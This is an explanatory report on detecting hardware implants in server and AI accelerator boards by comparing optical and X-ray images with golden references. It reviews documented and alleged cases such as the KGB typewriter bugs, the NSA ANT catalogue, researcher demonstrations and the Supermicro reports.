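# X-ray and optical inspection of server boards against golden reference images

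## How a board is compared with a golden reference

Inspectors check a circuit board for tampering by comparing photographs or X-ray images of it with a golden reference, a trusted record of how the board should look. The reference may be a set of images, the design files from which the factory built the board, or a known-good board. Factories use the same kinds of machine to catch bad solder joints and missing parts. Automated optical inspection (AOI) uses cameras and controlled light, while automated X-ray inspection (AXI) shows joints and structures hidden from cameras. Tampering is harder to find than a production fault because whoever made the change may have tried to hide it.

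Inspectors mainly look for implants, also called hardware trojans. An implant is a part or circuit that someone has added to a board, or hidden in one of its parts, to spy on the system or change what it does. Inspectors also look for counterfeits. *FPIC* (2022), a paper on a collection of board images, defines these as parts or whole boards that a supplier misrepresents or that someone produced illegitimately, for instance from stolen designs.

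### What is on a server board

A printed circuit board is a laminate of thin copper layers alternating with layers of insulation, as Asadi shows in the lecture slides *X-ray Tomography Applications for Electronics*. On some layers the copper forms narrow lines called traces, which carry signals between parts. Other copper layers are nearly unbroken sheets that distribute power or serve as electrical ground. A via, a hole with a copper-plated wall, joins one layer to another. A lacquer called solder mask covers the outer surfaces, and printed lettering (the silkscreen) labels the parts and test points.

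In an example of an eight-layer board from the chipmaker Microchip, each copper layer is 0.035 mm thick and the whole stack is about 1.6 mm thick. The drawing notes for a 16-layer board from the University of Chicago, built for laboratory electronics rather than a server, allow traces as narrow as 0.13 mm (0.005 inch) in a board about 2.4 mm thick. To find an altered trace, an inspector has to resolve detail on that scale, on inner layers that no camera can see once the board is complete.

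Most of the parts on the surface are passive components (resistors and capacitors), many no more than a millimetre or two long. Chips come in packages, which hold the silicon and connect it to the board. A small chip may have eight visible metal legs along its edges. A processor usually has a ball-grid package, with hundreds or thousands of solder balls on its underside. During assembly, the balls melt in an oven and join the package to the board. The finished joints are hidden under the package, so only X-rays can show them.

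The baseboard management controller (BMC) matters more to an attacker than its size suggests. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as a small computer that runs separately from the server's operating system and lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when it is shut down. Administrators use BMCs to reconfigure servers and install firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a device. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from data centres and wrote nine working exploits. The BMC reads its firmware from a separate flash chip, which keeps its contents without power. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, typical BMCs load that firmware without checking that it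 is authentic. The few traces between the flash chip and the BMC are therefore an obvious place for an implant.

An accelerator board, which carries the chips that train and run AI models, is harder to inspect than a typical server board in almost every respect. On a marketing page, the board maker NextPCB gives 8 to 12 layers for a typical server board and 16 to 32 or more for the board under a set of graphics processors. For NVIDIA's Rubin servers, which are among the newest designs, the market-research firm TrendForce (2025) reports in *Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs* 24 layers in the switch tray and up to 104 in the midplane and some other boards, because traces there replace cables.

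The packages are larger too. They hold stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and in many designs a thin wiring layer called an interposer connects the two. NVIDIA and AMD rely on one such method, TSMC's CoWoS, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. The accelerator module specification from the Open Compute Project (OCP) describes a board of 102 by 170 mm that draws up to 1,000 watts. It has the accelerator on top, two large connectors underneath, a stiffener on each face, and a heat sink or cold plate over the whole module. Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* shows eight of these modules on one baseboard. With the modules in place, a camera above the baseboard records mostly heat sinks.

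### One inspection, step by step

Suppose someone has soldered an extra eight-pin chip to a server board and connected two of its legs to the data line between the flash chip and the BMC. The chip's body is about 5 by 4 mm. How does an inspection find it?

The inspector begins by capturing images. At a resolution of 0.02 mm per pixel, the chip covers about 250 by 200 pixels, and the narrowest trace in the Chicago drawing is about six pixels wide. A single image at that resolution can't cover a whole server board, so the machine takes many overlapping images and software stitches them together. Asadi used an overlap of 20 per cent for X-ray scans, which gave the software enough shared detail to match neighbouring images. In *The Big Hack Explained*, a survey prompted by Bloomberg Businessweek's disputed 2018 report of implants on server boards, Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020) warn that stitching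 can leave artefacts and uneven lighting in the combined image.

Next the software aligns the images with the reference. It locates features that have a fixed place in the design, such as registration marks or drilled holes, and calculates the shift, rotation and change of scale needed to line them up with the same features in the reference. A rotation error of a tenth of a degree moves a point 200 mm from the centre of rotation by 0.35 mm, nearly three times the width of a narrow trace. The software would then report a difference along every line in that part of the board, and the eight-pin chip would appear among thousands of spurious edges.

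With the images in register, the software computes the differences. In the simplest method it subtracts one picture from the other. If I(x, y) is the brightness of the inspected board at a point and R(x, y) that of the reference, the difference is

D(x, y) = |I(x, y) − R(x, y)|

and the software marks each patch in which D exceeds a threshold over more than some minimum area. The extra chip appears as a dark rectangle where the reference has bare solder mask. A second method compares lists instead of pixels. The software identifies every part in the image, writes out a bill of materials (the list of components and their positions) and checks it against the designer's list. The chip is then an entry with no counterpart. X-ray images permit a third comparison, with the layout files, because software can extract the copper pattern of each layer and compare its connections with those in the design.

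List comparison depends on how well the software recognises parts, and in early experiments it did so poorly. Mehta and colleagues trained a neural network to find components on a board, but it found only capacitors because they had no labelled examples of other parts. It would have missed the eight-pin chip. They also report that their methods were promising under controlled conditions but lost much of their accuracy when board colour, lighting and the density of parts varied as they do in practice. Pixel subtraction does not depend on recognising parts.

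Most differences between a board and its golden reference are not signs of tampering, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Two unaltered boards from one production line differ in the shape of their solder, the tilt of their capacitors and the shade of their lacquer. Factories also substitute equivalent parts from other suppliers, and they leave some positions empty on one model and fill them on another. Harrison and colleagues write that the measurement has to respond to manipulation while ignoring variation from manufacturing and the environment. A low threshold produces false calls, or alarms on unaltered boards, while a high one produces escapes, or altered boards that pass. An extra chip on bare lacquer exceeds any sensible threshold. The same chip is harder to catch in a position that the designer left empty for an optional feature, because a rule that tolerates approved variants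 may accept it.

Finally, a person or a second instrument resolves the remaining alarms. An operator looks at the chip under magnification, reads its markings and finds no such part in the design. An X-ray image then shows that its legs connect to the BMC's data line, which makes the finding serious. If the reference had come from a board with the same implant, the subtraction would have given zero and raised no alarm.

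### Why electrical tests can pass an altered board

Factories also test boards electrically, but Mehta and colleagues compare four such tests with visual inspection and conclude that each of the four can miss an implant, such as an extra chip.

| Test | What the tester does | What gets past it | Price given |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-circuit | Probes points on the finished board and measures resistance, capacitance and so on | Anything that leaves the probed points unchanged | $20,000 and up |
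| Functional | Feeds the board realistic inputs and measures its outputs | Anything that leaves the tested functions unchanged | $50,000 and up |
| Boundary scan (JTAG) | Sets and reads chip pins through a built-in test port | Anything that leaves the tested connections unchanged | $119 and up |
| Bare-board | Checks connections before assembly | Anything added during or after assembly | $2,000 and up |
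| Visual inspection | Compares images | Faults of function with no visible trace | $12,000 and up |

The prices are historical. Their dated sources run from 1986, for the bare-board test, to 2019, and nobody should budget from them.

An in-circuit tester presses a bed of spring-loaded pins against the board, touching thousands of points at once, or moves a few probes from point to point. At each point, it checks whether a reading is within a tolerance of the expected value. The eight-pin chip in the example mostly receives signals. It draws almost no current and adds a few picofarads of capacitance to one line, so the readings can easily stay within tolerance and the tester can miss it. If the line has no test point, the tester takes no reading there. Test points are hard to provide on dense boards with many layers.

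A functional test checks whether the board does its job. An added chip that stays dormant until a particular day, or until a particular pattern crosses the line, does not interfere during the minutes the test lasts, so the board can still pass. Boundary scan uses small circuits inside compliant chips to set a pin to 1 or 0 and read what arrives at the other end of a trace, which confirms that the trace is intact. It can miss an added chip that only reads the signal, because the chip does not change the value and is not part of the test chain, so nothing prompts it to respond.

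According to the survey's table, the bare-board test cannot detect trojans at all because the board is still empty. The claim in the text is only that the test cannot find implants added during assembly. This narrower claim is more defensible, because a rerouted trace on an empty board could well change a connection that the tester checks.

Mehta and colleagues, who advocate visual inspection, write that it can potentially detect every type of trojan if the inspector combines several kinds of imaging, but they report no trial that tests this. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measure how faint a realistic attack on a board can be, and no comprehensive study of how much untampered boards vary. Most papers report which of their own test cases their method detected. Imaging has an advantage over the electrical tests because it can detect a part that does nothing, but there is little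 data on how often it would succeed against a careful attacker.

### When someone can alter a board, and when someone can image it

Mehta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack by where they happen. Seeding happens during manufacture and requires detailed knowledge of how the target company works. Interdiction alters a device in transit between the maker and the customer. Repair offers another opportunity, since a technician has the board on a bench, a soldering iron, and an accepted reason to replace parts.

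The distinction between interdiction and seeding affects what a comparison can find. Interdiction usually affects only a few units, so an altered board differs from others of its kind, and almost any unaltered sample can serve as the reference. Seeding may affect a whole production run, in which case a sample from that run carries the implant too, and the inspector needs the design files or a board from elsewhere. An earlier image of the same board doesn't help against seeding either, as Harrison and colleagues point out, because the attack may predate the image. It can reveal later changes, including those made during repair, provided the inspector takes a new image whenever a technician legitimately replaces a part.

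A factory can photograph a board's inner layers before pressing them together, which is the only time ordinary cameras can see them, and then photograph the empty board afterwards. Cameras and X-rays both get their clearest view after the parts are mounted but before the heat sinks are added. Later inspections, on arrival at the data centre or after a repair, require someone to open the server and perhaps remove its cooling.

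Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's account of its servers for AI requests, describes checks at two of these points. Apple inventories the components and takes high-resolution images of them before it seals each server and activates a tamper switch. When the servers reach the data centre, several teams check them again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple uses the seal and switch because an image shows a board's state only at the moment it was taken.

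Hoque, Yang and colleagues (2020) observe in *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* that any untrusted party in the supply chain can introduce a malicious alteration. That party could be the designer, the fabricator of the bare board, the assembler or one of its subcontractors, a parts supplier, the firm that builds the server, a carrier, a repair shop, or a government with power over any of them.

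A governed cluster is a data centre whose accelerators are subject to a rule or agreement that an outside party must be able to verify. If the rule limits what the accelerators may compute, the verifier needs reason to believe that each board still matches its maker's design. Apple inspects its own servers to guard against tampering by others, but in a governed cluster the operator is also a suspect, because it holds the boards for years and may have a motive to alter them. The operator, in turn, worries that inspectors who open servers and handle boards to look for implants could plant one.

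## Implants reported and demonstrated on circuit boards

The public record of implants is short, and most of it concerns typewriters, firewalls and ordinary servers. The quality of the evidence varies widely. Intelligence agencies' own papers document some devices, and two researchers built their own implants and publicly described how well they worked. The most famous case, Bloomberg's account of spy chips on Supermicro servers, rests largely on anonymous sources, and the companies concerned deny it. Disputed cases can still suggest where to look, since most of the alleged hiding places are physically possible, but they don't show how often implants occur.

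### Devices documented by intelligence agencies

The best-documented search for implants, which ended in 1984, found them in typewriters. From 1976 the KGB put miniature eavesdropping circuits and radio transmitters into 16 IBM Selectrics at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1984* (2024). The circuits copied whatever the staff typed and broadcast it at intervals to KGB engineers. Few claims about implants have such strong evidence. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had the altered machines in its own laboratories, and its historian Sharon Maneki later described the case in *Learning from the Enemy*.

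X-rays played a part in the discovery. The Beachwood Reporter, quoting IEEE Spectrum, recounts that the Americans had found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but couldn't work out what was feeding it, so they shipped all the equipment home. Tens of thousands of X-ray images showed nothing unusual before a technician spotted a small wire coil in one typewriter's power switch. The NSA engineer Charles Gandy took it for a transformer that supplied a lower voltage to something hidden, and he later found the other modifications. The implant was discovered because it needed power and because the technician knew that a switch doesn't need a coil. Server boards carry many coils for legitimate reasons, so a coil would be a much weaker clue there.

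The other large body of documents describes the NSA's own devices. In December 2013 Der Spiegel published 49 pages of the NSA's classified catalogue, *ANT Product Data*, which offers hardware and software to the agency's hacking unit. The pages date from 2008 and 2009. One of them, reproduced as text in *FIREWALK* by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014), describes an implant inside a stacked connector, the metal block at a computer's edge that holds a network socket and USB sockets. FIREWALK reads the network traffic passing through the connector, inserts its own traffic and communicates by radio. The price was $537,000 for 50, or about $10,700 each, and in August 2008 the device existed as a prototype. The Register (2013) remarks that it looks no different from a standard socket, so a camera would record the right connector in the right place.

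The catalogue lists the FIREWALK radio board as 16 by 16 mm. Other versions of the same radio measure 30.5 by 6 mm and about 51 by 11.5 mm because the engineers shaped each layout to fit its hiding place, so an inspector can't search for a standard shape. Some of the devices are not on the board at all. One in the COTTONMOUTH series is hidden in the plug of a USB cable and costs about $1 million for 50. Another combines a stacked USB connector with a radio relay elsewhere in the chassis. Wires join these two parts, and someone looking inside the case might notice the wires more easily than the altered connector.

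Three entries attach to internal connections. IRONCHEF relies on a hardware implant that uses the I2C bus in an HP ProLiant server, a slow two-wire line that chips share for housekeeping. If someone removes the NSA's spy software from the server, the agency can reinstall it through the implant's radio. BULLDOZER plugs into an expansion bus in a desktop computer. According to The Register, GODSURGE attaches to the JTAG debugging port of Dell PowerEdge servers, the type of port that testers use for boundary scan. It consists of off-the-shelf components that nobody could trace to the NSA.

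According to the catalogue, IRONCHEF and BULLDOZER reach their targets "through interdiction". In his 2018 conference talk *Modchips of the State*, the security researcher Trammell Hudson says that agency staff open the shipment, install the implant, reseal the box and send it on. Hudson considers this better than tampering at the factory because the implant reaches only the intended customer, and if the customer finds it, almost anyone along the route could have put it there.

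The catalogue is good evidence of what the agency could build, where it hid implants and what it paid, but weaker evidence of whether and where the implants were used. Its status lines range from "prototype" for FIREWALK to "released" and "deployed" for the software that works with BULLDOZER, and none of them identifies a customer's board. The sizes are also old, and by 2009 the engineers were already planning an "ultra-miniature" module with a processor, programmable logic and memory for tight hiding places, so a present-day equivalent is likely to be smaller than the boards above.

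Many of the catalogue's products add no part to the board. JETPLOW is altered firmware for Cisco firewalls, including the ASA 5505, and the catalogue lists it as widely deployed. DEITYBOUNCE alters the firmware of Dell PowerEdge servers, and someone without technical training could install it from a USB stick during an interdiction. Even a perfect image of such a machine would match the golden reference, so a clean image cannot rule out altered firmware. The hardware security firm River Loop Security (2018) reports that it has seen numerous compromises through modified firmware, either during manufacture or in a later update. An attacker who can get what he wants from firmware has little reason to risk soldering a part to the board.

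### Trackers in AI server shipments

The most recent case directly involves AI hardware, though the devices record location instead of data. The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries an August 2025 Reuters report. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that US authorities secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips to catch buyers who divert them to China in violation of export restrictions. Five others in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro (also written Supermicro).

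Most of these trackers were in the packaging. Two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro machines. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone. None of the sources mentioned a tracker soldered to a circuit board.

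No agency confirmed the reported use of trackers in shipments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia*, the Commerce Department, Homeland Security and the FBI gave Reuters no statement. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to place trackers in its shipments, Super Micro would not discuss its security practices, and AMD did not reply. Nvidia said that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, but this does not rule out devices added later by others. Tom's Hardware also cites court papers from a smuggling case in which a suspect told others to check for a tracker. This shows that smugglers expected to find trackers, but not that agents had placed one in that shipment.

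The reports are plausible, since US agents have used location trackers in export cases for decades. They matter for board inspection mainly because a machine that images only the board might never record a tracker taped inside the chassis, even though it would be obvious to anyone who opened the server. The case also shows that a government may add hardware to a server for reasons it considers legitimate, without telling the maker or the owner. An outside verifier who finds an unexplained device would have to consider that possibility before accusing the operator.

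### What two researchers built

Hudson tested whether a small part on a server board could compromise the BMC. His implant replaces one resistor on the line that carries data from the flash chip to the BMC. The resistor is a standard 0603 size, about 1.6 by 0.8 mm, and the implant uses only the resistor's two connections. The implant alters some of the data while the BMC starts up, and the BMC then runs commands that Hudson chose. He said someone with the right soldering tool could swap the two parts in seconds.

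Hudson's stage demonstration used an emulated BMC instead of a real server. On real hardware, he said, the implant worked about one time in eight. It was also larger than the resistor, and TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200* reports that external wires connected it, so even a careless optical inspection should have found it. Hudson argued that a chip manufacturer could fit everything into the outline of the resistor. This is credible because very small processor cores exist, but he did not build such a part.

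Low reliability may help the attacker. A failed attempt seldom crashes the server, so the owner can't easily tell which machines are affected. Reading the flash chip doesn't reveal the implant, because the chip's contents are correct and the implant alters the data after it leaves the chip. Replacing the chip leaves the implant in place. An audience member asked whether the voltage across the supposed resistor would change occasionally, and Hudson agreed that it would. Measuring that voltage could expose the implant, but the investigator would first have to suspect that particular resistor.

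A camera can resolve a part as small as a 0603 resistor, which covers 80 by 40 pixels at the 0.02 mm per pixel used in the example above. However, a finished version of Hudson's implant would leave the number and positions of parts unchanged. Optical comparison could then rely only on small differences in the body, markings or solder, all of which vary between honest suppliers. X-rays offer a better chance of detection because, as Hudson points out, chips look clearly different from resistors and capacitors in an X-ray image.

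In 2019 Monta Elkins, of the security firm FoxGuard, soldered a chip to the board of a Cisco ASA 5505 firewall to show how cheaply an attacker could add a part. He chose that model because it was the cheapest on eBay. According to Computing's *Tiny $2 spy chip can be added to IT hardware*, the chip cost $2 and the tools $190. Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019) describes the chip as 5 by 5 mm and placed beside the serial port, which administrators use to configure the firewall. When the firewall started, the chip posed as an administrator and created a new administrator account. Nexus Decode's *Planting Tiny Spy Chips in Hardware Can Cost as Little as $200* (2019), a repost of Wired's article, adds that Elkins expected the method to work on other Cisco firewalls with the same password-recovery feature. Cisco said it was investigating.

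Inspection can reveal such chips, although Sophos News calls them impossible to see. In the same example image, Elkins's chip would cover 250 by 250 pixels in a place where the reference has no such part. The Sophos description may be fair for an administrator who never opens the case. Schneier (2019), in *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer*, quotes Wired's more cautious report that, by Elkins's account, most administrators probably wouldn't notice. However, Elkins had deliberately made his chip easy to find. Boing Boing (2019) reports that he could have used a smaller one, or put this one under a radio-shielding can, the metal lid that covers some circuits. If the chip were under a can, a camera would show only the lid, and the inspector would have to lift it or use X-rays.

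Neither researcher showed that anyone has used such an implant against a real target, but they did refute the idea that only a state could make one.

### The Supermicro reports

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had planted spy chips on server boards from Supermicro, an American company whose boards came from contractors in China. According to the claims, which Mehta and colleagues describe in detail, agents bribed or threatened factory managers into changing the board designs to add a tiny chip that looked like a signal-conditioning coupler, a common component. The chip was supposedly connected to the BMC, through which it could make the server contact outside computers and accept new code. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources and said almost 30 companies were affected, including Amazon and Apple. It also alleged that Amazon's security staff in Beijing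 had found thinner chips embedded in the fibreglass between a board's layers.

Hudson's talk collected several unusually direct denials. Amazon said that it had never found modified hardware or dealt with the government over any. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said that there was no truth to the report. The US Director of National Intelligence said that officials had seen no evidence for its claims. Supermicro said that no customer or law enforcement agency had ever told it of malicious chips. In February 2021 Bloomberg published a second long report, alleging that US investigators had followed tampering with Supermicro products for years, and Supermicro rejected that one too. Neither report produced a board that outsiders could examine.

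Mehta and colleagues mention the denials but tell Bloomberg's 2018 story largely as fact, at one point describing the government's evidence as conclusive. Their chronology is also unreliable, since they place Supermicro's removal from Nasdaq after its denials but date it to August 2018, about six weeks before Bloomberg published the story. Their survey is useful on inspection methods but adds no independent evidence for the hack.

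Supermicro questioned whether the alleged attack was feasible, arguing that an outsider without full knowledge of the design could hardly make an added part work. Hudson disagreed, since the flash chips are standard products with published data sheets and he had done it himself. But he agreed with the company that the factory is a bad place to do it. Adding a trace or via requires changes to the etching or drilling, and factories inspect the bare layers optically and test the connections electrically. Supermicro also had staff watching the assembly line and X-rayed its boards. Staff at the bare-board factory also don't know which customer will receive a given board, so an attacker targeting a few customers would have to alter many boards.

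Most of these checks compare the board with the manufacturing files. An audience member asked Hudson what would happen if the attacker changed those files to match the altered board. Hudson agreed that this was possible, but thought Supermicro would probably catch it if a separate company made random checks against the original design. Altered design files would be another way for the implant to get into the golden reference.

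The claim about chips buried inside the board is the hardest to believe. In the eight-layer board from Microchip described earlier, the insulation between neighbouring copper layers averages about 0.2 mm. Chipmakers can grind silicon thinner than that, so a chip could be thin enough to fit. But someone would have to place it accurately while the factory presses the layers together, and connect it to the right copper without making the board fail its electrical tests. If an investigator found the chip, its position would prove that the board was tampered with at the factory, so an attacker who wanted to stay anonymous would do better to intercept the finished server.

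Hudson describes how Sophia D'Antoine's group looked for the chips by tearing down Supermicro boards and analyzing them with X-rays. Several parts that the group couldn't explain at first turned out to be ordinary signal-conditioning components. He also notes that people have mistaken the coils inside network sockets for implants. Such searches produce false calls even when experts carry them out, and they can't rule out implants on boards that nobody examined.

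Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer with long experience of overseeing electronics manufacture, assessed the Bloomberg story in a 2019 talk at a Microsoft security conference in Tel Aviv. Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks* summarises the talk. Huang concluded that the story fails Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation. One of his reasons was that Bloomberg described cunning spies whose implants still looked like implants, although a capable attacker need not leave an implant that can be distinguished from a normal component. In his account, most hardware tampering has a commercial motive, such as selling cloned network switches or passing off other counterfeit or recycled parts.

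Huang's first point weakens Bloomberg's story, but it is also bad news for inspectors, because if the best implants look like normal parts, people will mostly notice the clumsy ones. German researchers have experimented with concealing implants under components and inside boards. Huang also stresses the gap between when hardware is checked and when it is used. A computer can verify a program's digital fingerprint just before running it. An equivalent hardware check would have to cover every transistor and wire, whereas board imaging covers some of the wires and none of the transistors. Someone would have to take the hardware apart, which is impractical and would probably destroy it.

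The Supermicro story remains unproven on the public evidence. Seventeen sources are a lot for a news report, but one confirmed chip would have been enough to prove it, and none has been made public despite years of attention from people with X-ray machines and strong reasons to look.

### The cases as inspection targets

The table lists a sign that an inspector could look for in each case. The sign for the typewriters comes from the actual search. The others are inferences from the descriptions, and most are untested.

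| Case and evidence | Size | Place | Connections needed | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGB typewriter bugs (documented) | Not stated | Power switch and other parts of the machine | Power supply | Coil inside a switch, seen by X-ray |
| FIREWALK (documented as a product) | Radio board 16 × 16 mm | Inside a stacked network and USB connector | Network lines in the connector | None outside; extra circuitry in an X-ray image |
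| COTTONMOUTH, two-part version (documented as a product) | Not stated | Stacked USB connector, with a relay in the chassis | USB lines and wires to the relay | Unexplained wires and a second device |
| IRONCHEF's implant (documented as a product) | Not stated | HP server | I2C bus | Extra part or wiring on the bus |
| GODSURGE (documented as a product) | Not stated | Debugging port of a Dell server | JTAG lines | Hardware on a port that is empty in the reference |
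| Shipment trackers (reported by anonymous sources) | Up to about a smartphone | Packaging or server interior | None reported | Loose device, possibly outside the board image |
| Hudson's implant (demonstrated) | Prototype slightly larger than a 1.6 × 0.8 mm resistor | Data line from flash chip to BMC | Two | Prototype: oversized part and wires. Refined version: chip-like structure in an X-ray image |
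| Elkins's chip (demonstrated) | 5 × 5 mm | Beside a firewall's serial port | Serial port lines | Extra chip, unless a shielding can covers it |
| Supermicro surface chip (alleged, denied) | Tiny; no reliable figure | Server board | Link to the BMC | Extra part resembling a signal coupler |
| Supermicro buried chip (alleged, denied) | Thin enough to fit between layers | Inside the board | Copper on inner layers | None on the surface; foreign object or altered copper in an X-ray image |

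## Optical comparison of a board's visible surfaces

An extra chip, a loose wire and hardware on an unused debugging port all sit on the surface of a board, where an ordinary camera can record them. In 2020, Mehta and colleagues put the price of a camera at $100 to $5,000 and the imaging time at seconds per image. Factories already photograph their boards in AOI machines, but those machines may miss an extra chip. Weiss (2025) writes in *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* that conventional AOI mostly applies fixed rules about a part's presence and orientation. A chip on an empty stretch of board can lie outside every position the rules cover. Weiss works for Cybord, which sells inspection software meant to close this gap, so he has an interest in stressing it. Even so, an inspector looking for tampering has to compare the whole surface, including the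 areas that should be empty.

### Capturing the surface

The camera points straight down and is mounted rigidly because vibration blurs fine detail. For the *FPIC* images, the photographers set a two-second delay to let the camera stop shaking and a two-second exposure to reduce noise.

Lighting matters as much as the camera because it determines which surfaces look bright. Flat surfaces, such as a chip's lid, reflect light from directly above back into the lens, while sloping solder reflects it away and looks dark. Under low-angle light, the solder looks bright and the flat surfaces look dark, and scratches and engraved markings stand out. AOI machines therefore photograph each spot several times under lamps at different heights, often in different colours. Together the images show which way each surface slopes, so the shape of the solder can reveal a replacement part even when its body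 looks right.

A photograph from above does not record height. To measure it, a projector casts a pattern of stripes onto the board from one side, and the camera records how far each stripe shifts where it crosses a part. If the projector is tilted by an angle θ from the camera's line of sight, a surface at height h moves the stripe by

d = h tan θ

At 45 degrees, a part 0.3 mm tall moves the stripe by 0.3 mm, or 15 pixels at the 0.02 mm per pixel of the earlier example. Height can expose a piggybacked chip, which is soldered on top of another. It may look like the original from above, but it stands about twice as tall. Mehta and colleagues report resolutions as fine as 0.0025 mm for projected patterns and 0.002 mm for laser interferometry, which costs far more. Neither method produces an ordinary picture, so the inspector still needs a camera to read part numbers.

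### How many pixels fall on a small part

The smallest passive parts in common use measure 0.4 by 0.2 mm (size code 01005). At 0.02 mm per pixel, such a part covers 20 by 10 pixels. This is enough to see whether the part is present, has shifted by a few hundredths of a millimetre, and has solder at both ends, but not to tell a resistor from another device with the same outline, because parts this small usually have no markings and only about half the pixels fall on the body between the metal ends.

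Many studies use coarser images. Starodubov, Abu Ebayyeh and colleagues (2022), in *Printed circuit board inspection*, photographed 100 boards at 5,496 by 3,672 pixels per image. Their largest board measured 350 by 250 mm, so each pixel covered at least 0.068 mm. At that scale, a 01005 part would cover about 6 by 3 pixels, and a trace 0.13 mm wide would be two pixels across. At 0.02 mm per pixel, the same camera would cover only 110 by 73 mm at a time. With an overlap of roughly a fifth, one side of the board would need about 16 images, or 64 with each repeated under four kinds of lighting.

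Software can lose this detail again when it shrinks the image to fit a neural network. These networks usually take small square inputs, which measure 640 by 640 pixels in Weiss's system. If an image of an entire 350 mm board were shrunk to that size, each pixel would cover 0.55 mm and the smallest part would be narrower than one pixel. Cutting the image into patches avoids the loss but requires more computation.

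### From two images to a list of differences

To align the image with the reference, as in the earlier example, software often uses an affine transformation. It carries each point (x, y) of the image to a point (x′, y′) of the reference and allows for shift, rotation, stretching and skew:

x′ = ax + by + c
y′ = dx + ey + f

Three registration marks that don't lie on one line give six equations, enough to solve for the six unknowns. With more marks, the software computes the values that best fit all of them.

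A board without printed marks still has thousands of corners and spots that can be used to align the two images. *ChangeChip* (Fridman, Rusanovsky and Oren, 2021) describes a complete comparison system that works this way. The system computes a numerical description of the area around each point and finds the most similar description in the other image. Many of these matches are wrong because circuit boards are full of near-identical pads. The system therefore drops a match unless the best candidate is clearly closer than the second best, which removes about 90 per cent of false matches and under 5 per cent of true ones. It then fits the transformation between the images to small random sets of the remaining matches and keeps the version that agrees with the most other matches.

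An affine transformation treats the board as flat, which it isn't. If the camera's angle changes by one degree between the two photographs, the top of a connector 10 mm tall moves by 0.17 mm, or almost nine pixels, relative to its base. Fridman and colleagues warn that photographs taken from different directions show different sides of the same part, which the software reports as changes. They recommend taking both images in the same setup.

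Next comes brightness. Lamps age, and one corner of the image may be darker than another. Edula, Badwe and Bagade (2026), in *RefDiffNet*, correct each pixel by the average μ and standard deviation σ of the 7 by 7 pixels around it:

N = (I − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here I is the pixel's original brightness and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a stronger lamp turns every value I into aI + b, the average becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation aσ, so N barely changes. But the correction also removes differences in shade that could matter for security work. In the middle of a plain surface, every pixel equals the local average, so N is close to zero whatever the shade. A grey chip in place of a black one would then differ mainly along its edges and in its markings. A brightness correction also cannot remove glare. Fridman and colleagues found that matching the overall brightness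 of two images did not deal with reflections from shiny parts.

The software can now subtract the images, as in the earlier example, or score how similar they are patch by patch. Edula and colleagues keep the sign of the difference because missing copper and extra copper produce opposite signs. Fridman and colleagues describe each pixel by the colour differences in a 5 by 5 window around it, sort the pixels into 16 groups by how much they changed, and discard the groups with the least change.

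A single threshold for the whole board works poorly because solder varies far more than flat lacquer. *FLASH* (2026), which describes how to produce artificial defects to train inspection software, sets each pixel's threshold according to the surrounding noise and ignores differences that a small alignment error could explain. The software then joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions, deletes those too small to matter and shows the rest to an operator.

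### Methods that learn what a normal board looks like

Machine learning can replace several of these steps. Most directly, a network trained on labelled photographs can find and name the parts for the list comparison described earlier. Text recognition can then read the markings on the larger chips. Pixel subtraction would show a different manufacturer's logo or an unexpected part number only as a smudge.

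Another approach needs no examples of tampering. In *Towards Pixel-Wise Anomaly Location for High-Resolution PCBA via Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on photographs of good boards. They cut each photograph into patches of 128 by 128 pixels, damaged the patches artificially and trained the network to restore them. Given a photograph of a board with an extra chip, the network should fill in the bare surface normally found there, and subtracting this restored image from the photograph reveals the chip. The network also needs each patch's position on the board, because many positions look alike.

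The restored image replaces the golden reference and has the advantage of reflecting the variation among hundreds of good boards. Weiss also uses multiple boards, 20 to 100 of them, to learn the normal range of positions. Samples of this size can still miss legitimate variation. If 2 per cent of good boards carry a capacitor from a second supplier, a random sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none, and even a sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance. The software would then raise a false call on the first such board it inspected.

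### How tolerances hide small changes

Besides the differences in solder and suppliers already described, untampered boards vary because parts drift slightly while the solder is molten, each new batch of chips has a new date code, and dust settles on the boards. All of these differences can cause false calls, which take up an operator's time. The people who run the machine therefore loosen the rules until the alarms stop, which also makes tampering easier to miss.

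If parts may shift by 0.1 mm in any direction, the software has to ignore a band five pixels wide on either side of each edge, and a substitute that is 0.1 mm longer at each end fits inside that band. The simplest way to handle changing date codes is to ignore the whole marking, but then a different chip in the same package passes. A better system ignores only the date and reads the rest. When a capacitor comes from two suppliers, the software should treat the two versions as separate normal appearances. If it averages them into one broad range, it will accept anything in between.

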